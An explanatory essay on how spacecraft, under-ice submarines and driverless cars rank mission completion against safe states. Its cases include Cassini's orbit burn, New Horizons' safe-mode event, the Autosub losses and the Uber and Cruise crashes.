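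Putting a critical event ahead of the spacecraft's safety could still lead to the loss of the probe. According to Hayden and Tumer, JPL's design principles call for safe mode when a fault threatens the spacecraft's survival. If a slow leak would ruin a probe next week but not stop today's burn, that principle conflicts with the priority given to critical events. Under the 1995 guide, the burn takes priority.

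### Cassini's 96-minute burn

Cassini reached Saturn on the night of 30 June 2004, after almost seven years in flight. To enter the planned orbit, it had to fire its main engine for 96.4 minutes. According to *Saturn Orbit Insertion is a time of nervous anticipation* (Harwood, 2004), which describes the plan from interviews with the engineers, it needed more than 85 minutes to reach any usable orbit. Missing the burn would have reduced a $3.3 billion mission, with four years of orbits planned, to a single flyby. The burn was one of only three critical sequences of the mission, along with the launch and the relay of data from Huygens, the European probe that Cassini was carrying to Saturn's moon Titan.

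Harwood (2004) reports in *Cassini mission hinges on Wednesday's engine firing* that a radio signal took 83 minutes to travel between Cassini and Earth. If the engine had stopped 40 minutes into the burn, engineers would have found out at minute 123, and their reply could not have reached Cassini before minute 206.

If Cassini had entered safe mode during the burn, engineers would have needed at least 48 hours to bring it back over its slow emergency radio link. It had only a seven-hour window to complete the burn and still enter some orbit, though perhaps not one the scientists liked. The signal delay alone would have allowed help from Earth, because if the window had opened when the burn began, a command arriving at minute 206 would have left more than enough time for the remaining 56 minutes of thrust. Engineers also planned to receive only a plain carrier signal during the burn. From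 its frequency, they could tell whether the probe was slowing down, but not what had gone wrong.

Cassini therefore had to deal with faults by itself, and its engineers changed its protection in several ways:

- They disabled the monitors on the radio, which the burn didn't need.
- They disabled the monitors on the main computer too, because a separate computer controlled the probe's attitude and could finish the burn alone.
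- They kept the monitors for pointing and thrust active, because a fault in either could ruin the burn.
- They replaced safe mode with a repair and a restart.

The restart used a method called mark and rollback. The sequence contained marked points, and after a repair the software would return to the last good one, resend the commands needed to restore the probe's settings, and continue from there.

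The burn would then resume on the backup engine, which had never been fired. The first engine might still work, but it would need at least two hours to cool, while the backup could start about ten minutes after the interruption. In the example above, the backup would light at minute 50 and finish at about minute 106, before the first news of trouble reached Earth. Waiting for the first engine to cool would delay the finish to at least minute 216, well after the probe's closest approach to Saturn at minute 87. Julie Webster, the lead spacecraft engineer, said the quick switch was meant to keep the overall cost down.

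Switching engines would also have ended the observations planned for the arrival, which the engineers expected to be their closest look at the rings. Reaching orbit therefore ranked above both the hardware's safety and the science.

Cassini's mission plan still protected the spacecraft where doing so did not interfere with the engine burn. Before the burn, Cassini had to cross the plane of Saturn's rings, where a speck of debris could have crippled it. The plan was to point its large dish antenna forwards as a shield during the crossing, then turn the spacecraft around to fire the engine.

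Cassini entered orbit, and Morgan lists no entry into safe mode that year. The probe may never have needed its special protection, so we can't tell from this how well the protection worked. The evidence for the restart comes mostly from a ground simulator, in which engineers deliberately broke components and checked the response.

### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

New Horizons could not enter orbit around Pluto, so it had only one pass, on 14 July 2015, and most of the important observations fell within a few days of that date. The spacecraft went into safe mode on 4 July, ten days before the flyby.

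The main computer was compressing stored pictures while writing the flyby commands to its permanent memory, and the two jobs together overloaded it. The fault protection could no longer detect the computer's regular "heartbeat" signal, so it handed control to the backup computer and put the probe into safe mode. NASA blamed a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the command sequence and concluded that neither the hardware nor the software had failed.

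*New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (Bowman, 2023) describes the recovery. Engineers lost contact at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it 77 minutes later, with the probe spinning slowly and running no command sequence. Sending a message and receiving the reply took almost nine hours. The team calculated that it had time for four such exchanges before the flyby sequence was due to start on 7 July, and planned to use three, keeping one in reserve. By about 9:30 a.m. on 6 July, some 44 hours after losing contact, the team had confirmed the last steps of the recovery, and the sequence began on schedule.

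*New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports that the probe lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, and that none of the 30 was essential. Safe mode had done its job with a tolerable loss. The same 44-hour interruption, starting a day before closest approach, would have defeated most of the mission's purpose.

New Horizons had a separate set of fault responses for the flyby, called encounter mode, in which the software tried to correct every fault on board and continue the sequence (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023, *The New Horizons Spacecraft*). The probe could not enter safe mode until it had left encounter mode. If the command to leave failed, a timer would end encounter mode and the probe would go into safe mode.

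| Response to a computer fault | On 4 July | During the flyby |
|---|---|---|
| Command sequence | Stopped | Rejoined after a reboot |
| Who restores normal work | Engineers on Earth | Software on board |
| Time to recover | About 44 hours | About 7 minutes |
| Safe mode | Entered at once | Blocked until exit or time-out |

New Horizons also had to recover differently from Cassini. Cassini needed a certain total amount of thrust, so it could pause and continue from where it had stopped. New Horizons was flying past its target, and a picture planned for 11:00 would show the wrong patch of sky if taken at 11:07. It therefore had to rejoin the sequence at the current time and skip whatever it had missed. The planners scheduled each of the most important observations twice, at least seven minutes apart, and stored the copies on separate recorders so that a single reboot could not spoil both.

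The planners also left time for recovery from safe mode when they scheduled encounter mode. They estimated that recovering from an unfamiliar fault would take about four days, and most of the essential observations began three days before closest approach, so they set encounter mode to begin seven days before closest approach. A fault just before encounter mode would have left enough time to recover, and a fault during it would have triggered the quick response. The overload on 4 July happened before encounter mode began, when the planners still considered safe mode acceptable.

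On 12 and 13 July, New Horizons sent Earth a sample of the best data from each instrument, in case the spacecraft did not survive the flyby.

### Who holds the authority

Almost anyone on a factory floor can press the emergency stop, but nobody could have intervened in time during Cassini's burn or New Horizons' flyby. The people with override authority therefore had to use it beforehand. Cassini's controllers sent their last commands about four days before the burn.

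Bowman's team began writing the commands for New Horizons' 2015 Pluto flyby in early 2008. It built 20 versions of the main sequence and rehearsed parts of the flyby on the probe itself in 2012 and 2013. The principal investigator, who led the science, and the project manager decided what to do about problems that remained after the reviews. At JPL, the manager of the operations team approves the sequence for a critical event and any exceptions to the flight rules, according to Hayden and Tumer. Before that, the team has to test the sequence on a simulator under both normal and faulty conditions and pass a readiness review.

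The New Horizons team waited until 2 July, twelve days before the flyby of Pluto, to decide whether to shield the probe from dust. Astronomers had discovered two more small moons of Pluto in 2011 and 2012, which raised the worry that dust around the planet could destroy the probe. The team prepared a second version of the flyby in which New Horizons would fly with its dish antenna forwards for four hours as a shield, as Cassini had done at Saturn's rings. This would have meant dropping some observations or moving them to worse times. After the last search for hazards found nothing, the managers chose the unprotected version.

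Engineers decide in advance which events are important enough to risk the probe. The probe has no authority to make that decision itself, and its software and clock only carry out the sequence stored on board. JPL recommends two separate ways to enable or disable each fault response, one controlled by the stored sequence and the other by ground control or the fault protection itself. A sequence can therefore lift a protection just before a burn and restore it afterwards without a message from Earth.

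A weakness of this arrangement is that nobody can withdraw the authority if circumstances change. The timer on New Horizons' encounter mode partly makes up for that, because the override would have expired even if the probe had become stuck in a mode that blocked safe mode.

### Does disabling protection make a false assumption fatal?

Engineers who disable a monitor rely on their belief that the event doesn't need it, and they may be wrong. Cassini's engineers assumed that the attitude computer could finish the burn alone. Bob Mitchell, who managed the programme, told Harwood that software this complex inevitably still had bugs, even though every test had gone well. The overload on New Horizons is a good reason to take his worry seriously, since engineers had not found the timing flaw in years of preparation.

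Safe mode is useful against unexpected errors. JPL doesn't usually require fault protection to cover operator or design errors, but notes that it provides some protection against design errors anyway. On Cassini, fault protection also responded to two operator errors. Disabling monitors for a critical event removes some of this incidental protection when a mistake would do the most harm.

The designers reply that protection also relies on assumptions. NEAR, a NASA probe sent to the asteroid Eros, was firing its engine to prepare for orbit when its fault protection aborted the burn. Hayden and Tumer trace this to a limit on sideways acceleration set so low that the engine's normal start-up jolt exceeded it. The script for an aborted burn was also missing a command. The probe tumbled, and its thrusters wasted fuel by firing thousands of times. NEAR was able to try again and entered orbit around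 Eros in 2000, but Cassini would have had only one chance to enter orbit at Saturn.

Cassini's safe-mode record before it reached Saturn is a poor guide to the risk of a false alarm during an engine burn. A burn subjects the monitors to jolts and loads that don't occur during cruise, and NEAR's monitors tripped as its engine started. Cassini entered safe mode four times in the 6.7 years before arrival. At that rate, the chance of another entry during a 96-minute burn would have been about 1 in 9,000, but that estimate doesn't show that the danger is too small to justify special rules.

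Mars Polar Lander only partly supports the objection. As it descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and jolted a sensor, which falsely signalled that it had landed. The computer relied on that signal alone and shut down the engine about 40 metres above the surface, destroying the lander. A check against the altitude could have prevented the crash. But Hayden and Tumer also list a failure to pass on a requirement to disable the touchdown monitor while the legs unfolded.

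JPL's requirement for independent detections helps in such cases only if the sensors measure different things. Two accelerometers on NEAR would both have registered the harmless jolt. Checking whether the probe was turning off course could have distinguished a jolt from a fault, just as an altimeter could have distinguished an unfolding leg from a landing.

The objection is strongest when engineers disable a whole group of monitors because the event is important, without examining what each one does. Webster's account of Cassini suggests that it is better to judge each monitor by whether acting on its alarm could help complete the burn. The thrust monitor passed that test, but the radio monitor did not. NEAR's acceleration monitor might also have passed if it had had a higher limit and a working script for what to do next.

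## Submarines under ice: when the usual safe state means losing the vehicle

A spacecraft in safe mode can wait for weeks while engineers on Earth work out what went wrong. An autonomous submarine in open water also has a safe state. If something fails, it drops a weight, floats to the surface and radios its position to the ship. Under an ice shelf, the floating edge of a continental ice sheet, the same response traps it beneath ice that is typically 180 metres thick even at the seaward edge. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, put the chance of recovering a stranded vehicle at almost zero. A remotely operated vehicle might reach it if it is within a few hundred metres of open water. Further in, a team could try to drill down with hot water, but this would be expensive and the team would need to know exactly where to drill.

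Two accidents involving Britain's Autosub vehicles show how ice can prevent recovery. In the Celtic Sea, a faulty navigation sensor sent Autosub3 into the seabed, where it became entangled in a discarded fishing net. Its emergency beacon gave an estimated position, and a ship collected it a few weeks later, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3*. The centre's *Missing in Action* describes the loss of the earlier Autosub2, which became trapped under Antarctic ice. Its beacon gave a pinpoint location, but the team had to abandon the vehicle.

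A fault that is minor in open water can mean losing the vehicle under ice. In 1999 a software bug made the first Autosub circle in a 125-metre oval at its normal depth until the crew found it by listening for its pinger. In a worked example from Griffiths and Trembanis, an expert put the chance of losing the vehicle to this fault at 0.001 in open water and 0.7 under an ice shelf.

### Turning back instead of surfacing

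The usual solution is to make the safe state a place outside the ice. King (2021), in *Robotic exploration beneath the ice*, describes how this works on nupiri muka, an Australian submarine that has made short trips under an Antarctic ice shelf and longer ones under sea ice:

1. The vehicle spirals down to its working depth directly below the ship.
2. It loiters there until the crew sends an acoustic command to go. If no command comes, it eventually times out and waits for instructions or recovery.
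3. It heads under the ice. If any fault appears or any reading goes out of tolerance, it turns back to the loiter point.
4. If it reaches the end of its route, it returns to the same point.

Only a person can send the vehicle under the ice, but it can turn back without permission. The crew couldn't give permission anyway once the vehicle was far under the ice. Ran, a Swedish submarine, could exchange acoustic messages with its ship over only 2 to 3 kilometres, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Ran*.

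When Nupiri muka's forward-looking sonar detects an obstacle, the vehicle first tries to pass above or below it, and turns back only if it can't. But the way home may also be blocked. In August 2004, Autosub2 was returning from a 144-kilometre mission under Arctic sea ice when it met a deep ridge of ice that had drifted across its route. It found a way round after three attempts (Pebody, 2008, *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration*). A rule that ended the mission after one failed attempt would have stranded the vehicle.

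The vehicle has to stay close to the seabed to find its way back. Satellite signals don't reach it, so it calculates its position from its heading and its speed over the seabed, which it measures with sonar. Holding a set height above the seabed also keeps it away from the ice. Ran's navigation error was less than 0.08% of the distance travelled, or less than 80 metres after 100 kilometres.

Putting the vehicle's return ahead of protecting its parts means relaxing some self-protection limits. Stopping a motor with failing insulation might save the motor but strand the vehicle 50 kilometres under the ice. It is far better to get the vehicle back to the ship with a ruined motor. Steering poses the same problem. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes a trial in which an overheated rudder actuator melted its own wiring and left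 the vehicle circling. The current limit was set to 3 amps instead of the correct 0.3, which may have caused some of the damage. However, a limit that protected the actuator by cutting its power could also have left the vehicle unable to steer home.

Other limits become tighter. The vehicle has to turn back while it still has room to turn, and small faults that a crew might tolerate in open water become reasons to cancel a dive. Before one Autosub3 mission, engineers found a distorted holder that could have let the abort weight fall out on the way. If that had happened under an ice shelf, they would probably have lost the vehicle. King's team also rehearses each mission where feasible by sending the vehicle along the planned route and turning it round just before the ice edge.

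None of this helps a vehicle that has lost its power or propulsion. *AUV Exploration Under Ice* (King, 2016) lists the ability to land on the seabed or park under the ice among the requirements for a polar submarine. Parking might stop a disabled vehicle from drifting, but someone would still have to recover it.

### The loss of Autosub2

Autosub2 disappeared on 16 February 2005, on its second mission under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. It was about 15 kilometres from the edge, beneath 250 metres of ice. In a news report that May, *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'*, Fazackerley (2005) wrote that the robot had got into trouble and tried to float to the surface.

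The official inquiry was less certain, because nobody could examine the vehicle. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) concluded that an abort command and a loss of power were equally likely explanations. If the cause was an abort, the safety function may have caused the loss of a vehicle that could still have returned.

The inquiry put the chance that the original fault arose in manufacturing or assembly at 52%, in maintenance at 25%, in design at 14% and in operations at 7%. It recommended particular care with electrical connectors and wiring harnesses. Such care can prevent faults that better abort logic would only make less harmful. Autosub3's record supports the recommendation. On its first listed mission, in July 2005, a network failure made it abort to the surface after 1.5 kilometres, and later tests found badly crimped joints in the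 harnesses.

Strutt also criticised the team for having no formal procedure for assessing technical risk, which the inquiry called a major management weakness. The National Oceanography Centre, which owned the vehicles, needed such a procedure before it could send Autosub3 under another ice shelf. By 2007, only two autonomous submarines had tried such missions, and both were lost, Autosub2 on its second attempt and the other on its first.

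### From past faults to a survival curve

Under the procedure that followed, the vehicle's owner first sets the highest acceptable probability of losing it, based on its cost, its age and the owner's willingness to take risks. The chief scientist then lists the missions and their distances, and engineers estimate the probability of loss. If the estimate is too high, they must reduce the risk or drop missions.

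With so few missions under ice shelves, the engineers couldn't simply count losses. They asked outside experts to consider each fault in Autosub3's record and estimate the chance that it would have cost them the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice or under an ice shelf. Brito and Griffiths combined the answers in a survival curve:

S(r) = product of (1 − Pᵢ/nᵢ) for all faults up to distance r

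Here S(r) is the probability of surviving to distance r, Pᵢ is the judged chance that fault i causes a loss, and nᵢ is roughly the number of recorded runs still under way when the fault appeared. If 40 runs were still under way when a fault with P = 0.84 appeared, the curve would fall by 0.84/40, or 2.1%. In the ordinary version of this method, P is either 1 or 0. Autosub3 had survived every fault, so every P would have been 0, and the curve would have stayed flat at 100% and given the owner no information about the risk of loss.

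The published survival curve for ice shelves falls to about 0.90 at 30 kilometres and 0.88 at 100, so a vehicle sent straight under the ice for 100 kilometres would have about a 12% chance of being lost. Because most of the risk comes early, the crew can first run the vehicle for 30 kilometres in open water, where they can monitor and recover it. If it survives, its chance of surviving the next 70 kilometres under the ice would be 0.88/0.90, or about 98%.

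For the 2009 expedition to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, the centre's director set a limit for each of four sets of missions, and the initial estimates exceeded all four limits. "Fast ice" in the table is sea ice attached to the shore or the ice shelf.

| Planned missions | Highest acceptable chance of loss | Initial estimate, optimistic to pessimistic | Monitored distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
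| Minimum set, no fast ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum set, fast ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full set, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full set, fast ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The director thus required at least a 90% chance of survival for the least ambitious plan but accepted 77% for the most ambitious, presumably because it would produce more science. To meet these limits, the team redesigned an actuator that had flooded and added the monitored distances. At Autosub3's usual 1.7 metres per second, 43 kilometres takes about seven hours.

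### A collision under Pine Island Glacier

Autosub3 completed six science missions in January 2009, covering 510 kilometres under the ice in almost four days. McPhail, Furlong and colleagues say in *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV* (2009) that the vehicle "almost always" avoided collisions.

The exception came on the fourth of these missions. The vehicle was to travel 60 kilometres in, 100 metres above the seabed, and turn back there or sooner if it had to avoid an obstacle. At 55 kilometres its collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice, damaging its nose, the plumbing of a water sensor and a connector on its acoustic equipment. Its emergency response ended the mission, and it navigated on its own to the meeting point in open water.

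The avoidance system failed, but the reordered abort worked. If the vehicle had surfaced instead, it would have been stranded more than three times as far under the ice as Autosub2. Luckily, the impact also left its propulsion and steering working. Three of the centre's own experts later judged that such an incident under an ice shelf had a 58% chance of leading to the loss of the vehicle.

The missions had also revealed a seabed ridge about 300 metres high, and the chief scientist wanted two more runs to map it. The engineers added the collision to the model and estimated a risk of about 5% for each run, or 9% for both. The director approved them, and a test dive in open water showed no faults. On the next run, Autosub3 again went 55 kilometres in, but this time it turned back when the space between ice and seabed shrank to a set minimum. Both runs succeeded.

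The 9% figure may have been too low. Brito and Griffiths describe each run as 100 kilometres under the ice with a monitored distance of 48 kilometres. Their published formula gives 5% per run only if the 48 kilometres count as part of the 100. If all 100 kilometres come after the monitored stretch, it gives about 8% per run and 15% for both. That is still below the 20% limit for the full set of missions, though the earlier missions had already used up part of that allowance.

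### Few faults and two camps of experts

The model was based entirely on 69 faults in one vehicle, 63 of which outside experts judged. Almost all the faults had occurred in open water, so the figures for ice shelves relied partly on imagination. The experts also disagreed widely. Averaged over all the faults, their estimates of the chance of loss under an ice shelf ranged from 7% to 39%.

Brito and Griffiths responded by sorting the experts into optimists and pessimists and calculating a separate result for each group. That was better than a single average, which would have hidden the disagreement from the director. But only two of the eight experts were optimists about ice shelves, and the curve in the worked reading above is based on those two. The groups disagreed even about the abort to the surface after a network failure, the fault most like the suspected cause of Autosub2's loss. The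 pessimists gave it an 84% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf, and the optimists no more than 41%.

The experts were chosen in response to criticism that Griffiths, who was close to the development team, had made the judgements in earlier studies. The new panel had no ties to the centre, and its members rated their confidence in each answer. The centre's own staff still judged the last six faults. Four came from trials in June 2008, after the outside panel had finished. The other two, including the collision, arose on the Pine Island expedition, and the staff judged them while the expedition was waiting for a decision.

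A more serious weakness is how the team adjusted its risk estimate for repairs. After redesigning the flooded actuator, it removed all the judgements for that mission from the model, including those about a network abort that was only "possibly" a side effect of actuator or motor trouble, and about failing insulation in the propulsion motor. Both groups had given the abort more than a 70% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf. Unless the redesign fixed all three problems, the revised estimate was too low. Brito and Dawson (2020) later noted that research had not examined how reliably experts judge whether a repair will work.

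The centre used the method again for a 2013 deployment. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* extends it to new conditions by adjusting the experts' original judgements for the thickness and extent of the sea ice and the capability of the ship. This avoids convening a new panel each time, but any bias in the original judgements carries over.

### Ran under the Dotson ice shelf

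The University of Gothenburg's Ran had completed more than 40 missions under ice, which gave its team confidence (National Oceanography Centre, 2024). In early 2024 it failed to return from the last planned mission of an expedition to West Antarctica. The crew searched with acoustic instruments, a helicopter and drones. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme behind the expedition, says Ran is very likely still deep under the Dotson ice shelf.

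The team had taken precautions similar to those of the British and Australian teams. It programmed routes in advance and built up missions in stages, starting outside the ice and near the seabed. But 40 safe missions are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a vehicle with a 5% chance of loss on each mission, the published figure for Autosub3's last two runs, would survive all 40 about one time in eight.

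Nobody has recovered Ran, and its owner has not announced a cause. The replacement, Ran II, is due this winter with better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies", according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. Those upgrades would make sense whatever happened to Ran, so they are little evidence of why it disappeared. Insurance and a large donation are paying for Ran II. Anna Wåhlin, the oceanographer who led the expedition, said the team had known the risks and that she preferred this end to Ran gathering dust in a garage.

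## Driverless cars: braking that was suppressed and a stop that did harm

Unlike a submarine under ice, a driverless car can stop almost anywhere and someone can collect it, so its designers seldom have to worry about its survival. The harder conflicts are between the safety of different people. Hard braking may save someone in front of the car but injure someone behind it, and a stopped car may block an ambulance. In two accidents, designers' attempts to settle such conflicts in advance went wrong.

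### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit street in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

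| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified her | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle, standing still | None |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | None |
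| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The same | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Operator turned the wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software never predicted her path correctly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and started a new prediction. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect people to do that.

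Uber included the one-second delay deliberately. It defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (rate of change in braking) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. If the danger remained, the system braked at the permitted maximum only if that would prevent the collision altogether. If it would not, the system sounded an alert and slowed gently.

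Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems have the same worry about nuisance activations. Uber had some reason for concern because other drivers had run into the back of its test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents it recorded before Tempe, although the NTSB doesn't link those crashes to false braking. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in an experimental system. It objected to combining that delay with a design that didn't brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe.

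A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that both the one-second delay in braking and Uber's jerk limit increased the impact speed. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and already slowing slightly for a turn. Braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 30, which would still have been very dangerous. Braking immediately with the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash would have reduced it to about 22 mph.

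### The layers that should have caught the mistake

The Volvo had factory-installed emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both commanded braking.

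Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range for which Volvo rated the braking. But when a British research centre re-created the crash on a test track with a dummy and a bicycle, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

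The remaining safeguard was the operator, who could take over instantly by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob. She had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down again six seconds before impact and back at the road about one second before it.

The system gave no alert when it began suppressing its brakes, though an alert then might not have saved the woman. Most drivers take up to 1.5 seconds to respond even to an obvious hazard, according to research cited in a later investigation of a Cruise car, and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road herself. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent it, and it named her distraction as the probable cause.

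It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising operators poorly, and for failing to guard against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber seldom checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. It removed the suppression period and let the system brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. It moved its radars to another frequency, kept Volvo's braking switched on, and worked out with Volvo when each system would take priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. That result is encouraging but comes from much slower driving, which also makes a needless stop less dangerous.

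### San Francisco, October 2023

Five years after Uber's car did too little before a collision, a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), did too much after one. The main evidence is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her into the next lane, 21.5 feet in front of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. Within a tenth of a second it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

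| | What was true | What the software registered |
|---|---|---|
| The collision | The front of the car had hit her | A side impact |
| The woman | She was under the car | Her legs, briefly, but no person |
| The car's position | Already in the outermost lane | Not yet in an acceptable place to stop |
| Resistance at a wheel | Her body was holding the car back | Wheel slip |

The collision system inferred the point of impact from the object's last tracked position. The car's body had hidden most of the woman from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and only a raised leg was visible. The system classified the collision as a side impact and chose the milder response, which was to stop in the outermost lane. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a labelling error in its map made it continue. It would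 have stayed still if either the collision had been classified correctly or the map had been labelled correctly.

The software failed to recognise her as a person, but this made no difference at this point because Cruise's rules treated any unidentified small object as a possible pedestrian. The car applied this cautious rule to the person it had hit, but in the wrong place.

The checks meant to protect people had missed the woman, but a monitor of the car's own condition stopped it. As her body resisted the motion, one wheel turned more than the others. The mismatch put the car into a degraded state, and it came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

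Experts disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to command braking the moment she landed in its lane, and considered the collision possibly unavoidable. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, replies that the danger was visible earlier. The car had tracked both her and the Nissan on paths that were about to cross, but its planner checked only whether either would enter the car's own path. The pull-over is less disputed. Exponent itself concluded that an alert human driver would have felt the impact and investigated before moving.

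The report is limited as evidence. Its clients included Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) points out that it does not cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent's analysis is also heavily redacted, though its account of the pull-over is unflattering to Cruise.

### What followed at Cruise

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise halted its driverless fleet two days later. Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 cars, and its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. The company estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, that would mean between one such collision every two years and nearly five a year.

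Cruise's disclosures damaged the company more than its software did. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but they relied on a video to inform regulators, and poor internet connections spoiled some of the showings. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and then laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

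### Stop, pull over or carry on

Cruise's car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state meant for a driverless car that cannot continue its trip. A 2018 Arizona order describes it as a "reasonably safe state, such as bringing the vehicle to a complete stop", after the driving system fails. Despite the name, the standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available, as Koopman explains.

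Cruise had a ladder of five degraded states, which shows how a company can choose between the options:

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under tighter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
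| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The ladder has the car attempt less as its capabilities decline. This is sensible, but it is based only on the car's condition, and the danger depends just as much on the surroundings. Stopping in lane is right when a person is under the wheels but wrong on a railway crossing. Pulling over clears the road for a fire engine, but it requires the car to detect what is beside and beneath it. Continuing to drive may be the safest choice for a car with a minor fault in a tunnel, and the worst for one that has just hit something it can't identify.

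Cruise had a reason to favour pulling over. Its stranded cars had blocked traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco, and the city had complained loudly. Koopman suggests this pressure may have shaped the design, and recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision.

A calculation with invented numbers supports waiting. Suppose that moving a car with someone underneath does 100 units of harm, and that staying stopped in the lane for a minute carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a rear-end crash that does 20 units, or 0.02 units on average. Moving immediately is then better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 5,000. There is no basis for putting the chance that low when the software has just lost track of a pedestrian.

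### Rulebooks

Uber and Cruise both buried their rankings in special-purpose code. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes writing such rankings down openly. The method came from nuTonomy, a driverless-car developer.

In their scheme, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a score of zero or more for how badly it violates the rule. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking that may leave some rules unordered relative to each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

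Suppose, with invented numbers, that an empty driverless car can't stop before reaching a pedestrian. It can brake in its lane and hit the person at 5 metres per second, or swerve into either a parked car or a concrete barrier. The top rule in its rulebook scores the energy transferred to human bodies. Two lower rules, unranked relative to each other, score damage to other people's property and damage to the car itself.

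| Option | Energy to a person | Damage to others' property | Damage to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 900 joules | $0 | $200 |
| Hit the parked car | 0 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Hit the barrier | 0 | $500 | $9,000 |

Both swerves are better than braking in lane, whatever they cost, so the car damages itself to spare the person. The rulebook doesn't choose between the swerves, because each is better on one of two unranked rules, so a developer has to decide how to rank them. If the developer ranks other people's property above the car, the car hits the barrier. If the developer gives the two rules equal rank and adds up the dollars, the car hits the parked car, because the total damage is $6,000 instead of $9,500. With a passenger on board, the top rule would also cover harm to the passenger, and the barrier might lose its advantage.

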